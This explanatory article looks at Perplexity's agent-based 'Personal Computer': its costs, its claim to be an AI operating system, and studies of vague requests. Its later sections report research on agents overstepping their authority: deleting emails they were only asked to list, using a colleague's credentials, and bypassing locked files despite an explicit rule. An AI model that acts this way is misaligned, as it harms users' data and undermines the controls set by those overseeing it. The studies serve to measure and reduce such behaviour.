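Local-first mode needs the cloud to browse the web and use online apps, so the comparison with competitors' prices can't stay entirely on the Mac. Even if the shop's own list stays there, a search for "Northfield Clay blue mug wholesale price" reveals which supplier the owner is interested in. The mode can also use cloud models for harder reasoning. Voorhees reports that it asks for permission before using the cloud for any of these tasks. A careful owner would read the search terms before approving them, and would refuse to send the whole list when the agent needs help with one formula.

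*AgBench* recommends exploring a similar agent, one that runs locally, leads the work and requests specific help from the cloud. It also warns that hybrid systems don't necessarily cost less than cloud ones, although purely local work avoids the fees for cloud models. Perplexity's estimate that the cost falls from $0.65 to $0.415 may therefore not hold for other tasks.

Local work uses no Perplexity credits, but the hardware can cost more than the user saves. An M5 Pro mini costs at least $800 more than the cheapest M6 model. If each task run locally instead of on Opus saves $0.65, the owner would have to run about 1,230 tasks to recover that difference. If each task still needed some advice from Opus, the saving would fall to $0.235, and the owner would have to run about 3,400 tasks, or more than nine a day for a year. Both figures use Perplexity's estimates for a coding benchmark, and credit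 prices may differ. For somebody who runs one report a week, privacy would be the only good reason to buy the M5 Pro.

Free local work may also change what heavy users ask for. JetBrains suggests giving a local agent long, repetitive jobs that weren't worth paying for before. The shop owner could have the agent check five years of invoices for duplicate payments overnight without worrying about credits. Perplexity still requires a Pro, Max or Enterprise subscription for this, even though the owner's Mac does the computing, while JetBrains offers its local coding agent for free, with no registration.

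## What it means for an operating system to take objectives

An owner who asks the agent to check five years of invoices for duplicate payments describes a result and leaves the steps to the agent. According to The Next Web, Aravind Srinivas summed up this idea at Perplexity's Ask 2026 event: "A traditional operating system takes instructions; an AI operating system takes objectives."

The sentence claims that people now tell a computer what they want instead of how to do it, and that software working this way is an operating system. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a chatbot that books a restaurant table takes an objective, but people don't usually call it an operating system.

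Instructions and objectives also differ less sharply than the slogan suggests. "Rename this file" leaves the computer almost no choices, "sort my Downloads folder by project" leaves some, and "get the shop ready for Christmas" leaves nearly all of them. Ordinary operating systems already take a few objectives. For example, a Mac owner who turns on Time Machine never chooses which files to back up each hour. Users can now state almost any goal in everyday language, including goals no programmer planned for.

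### Doing a to-do list

Perplexity's own example, a to-do list, is a good test of this. In a description that Thurrott quotes, the company says, "You can ask it to DO your to-do list," and the agent will "reason how to accomplish each task". This is appealing because many people have already written the list. But people write to-do lists to remind themselves of things they already know, so a list leaves out most of what somebody else would need.

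Such a request is usually called *underspecified*. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses the term when the request and the available context together don't determine which actions the user wants. Whether a request is underspecified therefore depends on the context. For example, "Reorder blue mugs" is enough for an employee who placed the last six orders.

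Suppose the shop owner's list has three items:

| Item | What the owner leaves unsaid | How the system could fill the gap | What a wrong guess could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reorder blue mugs" | The quantity, the supplier and the budget | Repeat the last order it finds in Mail, or look for a note in Brain | Several hundred dollars and a shelf of unsold mugs |
| "Tell customers about January hours" | The recipients, the hours, and whether to send the message or only draft it | Take the hours from Calendar and the addresses from the last newsletter | Customers who arrive at a closed shop, or complaints from people who had unsubscribed |
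| "Clean up Downloads" | Which files it must not touch, and when to stop | Move old files to the Trash and leave recent ones alone | An invoice that the owner needs for a tax return |

These guesses are all sensible, but any of them could be wrong. The last order, for example, may have been unusually large because of Christmas. The question of when to stop also applies to the mugs. If the supplier has run out, the agent could try another supplier, order white mugs or leave the item open. An agent built to finish tasks may choose one of the first two, but many owners would want to hear about the problem before it spends anything.

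*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts responses to a vague request into three kinds: the agent asks a question, states an assumption and continues, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. A stated assumption, such as "40 mugs, as in September", can prevent a mistaken order only if the owner reads it before the order goes out.

Approval requests return some of these decisions to the user. The agent should probably ask before it orders the mugs or emails the customers. If the owner answers "make it 20", that is an instruction, so the to-do list becomes three objectives followed by a few instructions, which is still much less work than doing everything by hand. But the agent may move files to the Trash without asking. An approval request also shows only what the agent has decided to do, so it may not reveal that the address list is out of date.

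The user may also approve too much. For one group of 44 people in Yan's experiment, a model compared each action with the assigned task and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven actions that went beyond the task, and people still approved 46.1% of them. Some may have welcomed the extra actions.

### What people don't think to mention

Software agents have long misjudged what users want. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) quotes a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz that listed "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users" among the difficulties with such agents. Asking people to write better requests only partly solves the problem. As *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, people tend to omit what seems obvious to them, so they may not notice that anything is missing.

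In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try this with two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. In hour-long sessions, each participant attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or preparing slides for a talk. Most often used chatbots, but none had used an agent before.

Many participants did not know how much detail to provide. The researchers call the result "prompt gambling", because participants hesitated to send a request that might start a lot of unwanted work. Some wrote very long requests. Others gave only the first step, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task. One participant said the agent "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another complained that it never asked about the number of beds or the view when it chose a hotel room. A third asked for slides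 about bats and received mostly pictures, which would have suited an expert who could talk without notes.

In the same study, encouragingly for Perplexity, people with no experience of agents could state a goal and get something useful back. They generally completed their tasks and gave the agents average usability scores between 69.8 and 90.6 out of 100, depending on the task and the agent. One participant expected to have to supply source material for the slides and was delighted when the agent found it. However, the researchers chose simple tasks, and the novelty of the agents may have raised the scores.

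### What happens when a request leaves something out

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, measured the effect of particular gaps. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each, one complete and six with vague or missing information about the goal, the context or the limits. Five models, each running in four different harnesses, including OpenClaw, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers always scored the result against the complete version. These are the results for missing information:

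| What the request left out | Completed the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The limits, such as which data is off-limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is the most worrying for somebody who delegates a to-do list. A missing goal usually leads to an unfinished task, which the user will notice. But when only the limits are missing, the agents finish as often as before, and the result looks successful to the user.

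The test is harsh because agents can hardly follow rules nobody has mentioned, and the researchers gave them tools that would break those rules. But an owner who writes "Clean up Downloads" and forgets to mention the tax folder puts the agent in much the same position. The agents also rarely asked questions. Huang and colleagues estimate that if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, the share of runs that respected unstated limits would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%. For missing goals, completion would have risen from 13.8% to 38.0%.

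Vague requests explain only some of the poor results. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model play 44 users, who put 74 browser tasks into their own words. Nine agents met an average of 68.9% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44.1% when given the users' versions. In 59.9% of the cases that lost points, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely because the user never mentioned a requirement. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop for a review or a draft, so the lower score was unfair.

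Asking more questions did not help much either. The agents asked 609 questions, and 24% of them were about something the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. For a question to help, it has to be about the right missing detail, and the agent then has to use the answer correctly over many steps.

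The simulated users also often believed an unfinished task was done. On tasks that involved changing something on a website, they initially judged 56% of the failed attempts complete, compared with 27% after they saw what had actually changed. Real people may be more or less trusting than an AI playing them. The owner would be wise to look for the supplier's confirmation before crossing the mugs off the list.

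### When the agent does more than the user asked

An agent can also understand the goal correctly and still go too far in pursuing it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a user who asks which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent lists them but also archives and deletes some of the messages. None of them was important, so a test for harm alone would not detect the problem.

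The researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this kind and ran them with four models in three harnesses. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in almost the same share of runs that completed the task (19.1%). More reasoning made no overall difference. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't, though this doesn't prove that asking caused the difference.

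Zhang and colleagues based every task on a situation in which an agent had already overstepped. They therefore go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. However, they counted only the excesses they had defined in advance, so they could have missed others.

Lim and Neo (2026) found much less cause for concern on average in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They had an AI model continue 100 real coding sessions as the user, leading three agents into situations where they might overstep. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is the least concerning, the agents averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 over 900 sessions, and about seven in ten sessions scored 1. When an agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, it used the colleague's in only 1% to 6% of sessions.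 Serious overreach may therefore be uncommon in everyday work, at least in programming, but an agent that runs every day will eventually encounter a situation that could lead to it.

Stating the limits helps a lot. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so agents have to infer it. In that study, as *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises it, Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the request spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. But a written limit isn't always enough. In one of Lim and Neo's situations, a file the agent needed to edit was locked. After the researchers added an explicit rule against bypassing such locks, two of the models stopped bypassing them, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued.

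An agent could also use general good sense to decide which actions need permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with a request much like the shop owner's, "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent can reasonably move a file to the Trash without asking, but it should ask before permanently deleting one. The benchmark gave ten models pairs of situations that differed in one respect. The models were 17 to 63 percentage points less willing to act when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference, so an agent may not be more cautious about the email to customers just because customers will see it. Each result comes from only 12 pairs, so it may not apply to other situations.

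Every model also checked with the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A company that tests its agent by asking "Would you check with the user here?" could therefore greatly overestimate how often the agent will check during a task.

People also disagree about the right answer. Pochampally's three annotators were unanimous on only 79 of the 156 situations, so no default would suit every owner. Perplexity could let users set standing limits for each kind of task, such as "never spend more than $200" or "only draft messages to customers". This would probably prevent more mistakes than longer descriptions of the goal, especially if ordinary software enforced the limits. As Srinivas says, people can now give a computer a goal and often get a good result, but the experiments suggest they should add a few instructions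 about what the agent must not do.

### What macOS still does

In the technical sense, an operating system shares the processor and memory among programs, isolates the programs from one another and controls their access to hardware and files. Personal Computer has something similar to each of these, but on the Mac it relies on macOS for the real thing:

| Job | What macOS does | What Perplexity's software does |
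|---|---|---|
| Processor time | Decides which program runs on the chip at each moment | Decides which parts of a task run next, and on which model |
| Memory | Gives each program its share of the Mac's memory | Chooses which text and past work the model receives |
| Isolation | Keeps one program from reading or damaging another's memory | Limits local actions with Seatbelt, which belongs to macOS |
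| Access | Lets programs use files, the screen and the microphone only with permission | Asks the user to approve sensitive actions |

Personal Computer requires macOS, which suggests that it isn't a replacement for it. The Mac continues to work normally if the owner quits Personal Computer, but the agent on the Mac stops if macOS shuts down. Local-first mode also depends on macOS, because a model that runs on the Mac gets its memory and processor time from macOS like any other program.

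The cloud part is slightly more like an operating system, because it creates sandboxes for different tasks and keeps them separate. But those sandboxes are virtual machines, which need a conventional operating system inside them, usually Linux.

### The language model as an operating system

Researchers were using this comparison before Perplexity's product existed. In 2023 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, presented MemGPT, which treats the limited text a model can take in like a computer's main memory. An operating system moves data between memory and disk when a program needs more room, and MemGPT similarly moves text between the model's input and outside storage. Computer's summaries and Brain also deal with the limit on how much text a model can take in.

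AIOS, which researchers at Rutgers University published in 2024, extends the idea to many agents at once. When several agents need the same model, a scheduler decides whose request it handles next, just as an operating system shares a processor among programs. Other parts of AIOS manage memory, storage, tools and access. AIOS still runs on top of a conventional operating system and reaches the hardware only through it.

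Srinivas uses the term in a similar way. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, he described AI operating systems that coordinate models, tools and files while balancing privacy, performance and cost (Outlook Business, 2026). On this view, software counts as an operating system if it allocates the scarce resources, which are calls to expensive models and the user's attention. Srinivas also uses the term for an ambition. According to Albergotti (2025), he already had an operating system for the AI era in mind when Comet came out, and knew that the browser would fall short of it.

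The history of Windows offers some support. Early versions ran on top of MS-DOS, an older operating system that still handled much of the file work, yet many people thought of Windows as the system they used. If the shop owner comes to start every job by pressing both Command keys and rarely opens Finder or Mail, Personal Computer will have become the main interface in the same way. Microsoft could later move MS-DOS's jobs into Windows because it owned both, but Perplexity can't do that on a Mac, where Apple decides what programs can access.

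Another, technical reason to keep the two kinds of software separate is that file protection shouldn't depend on how the agent interprets a goal. The locked file in Lim and Neo's tests shows how this separation can fail. The system refused to let the agent write to the file, but an agent that could also change the file's permissions could unlock it. During a cleanup of Downloads, a separate Mac account that can't open the tax folder will protect it better than an instruction in the shop owner's request.
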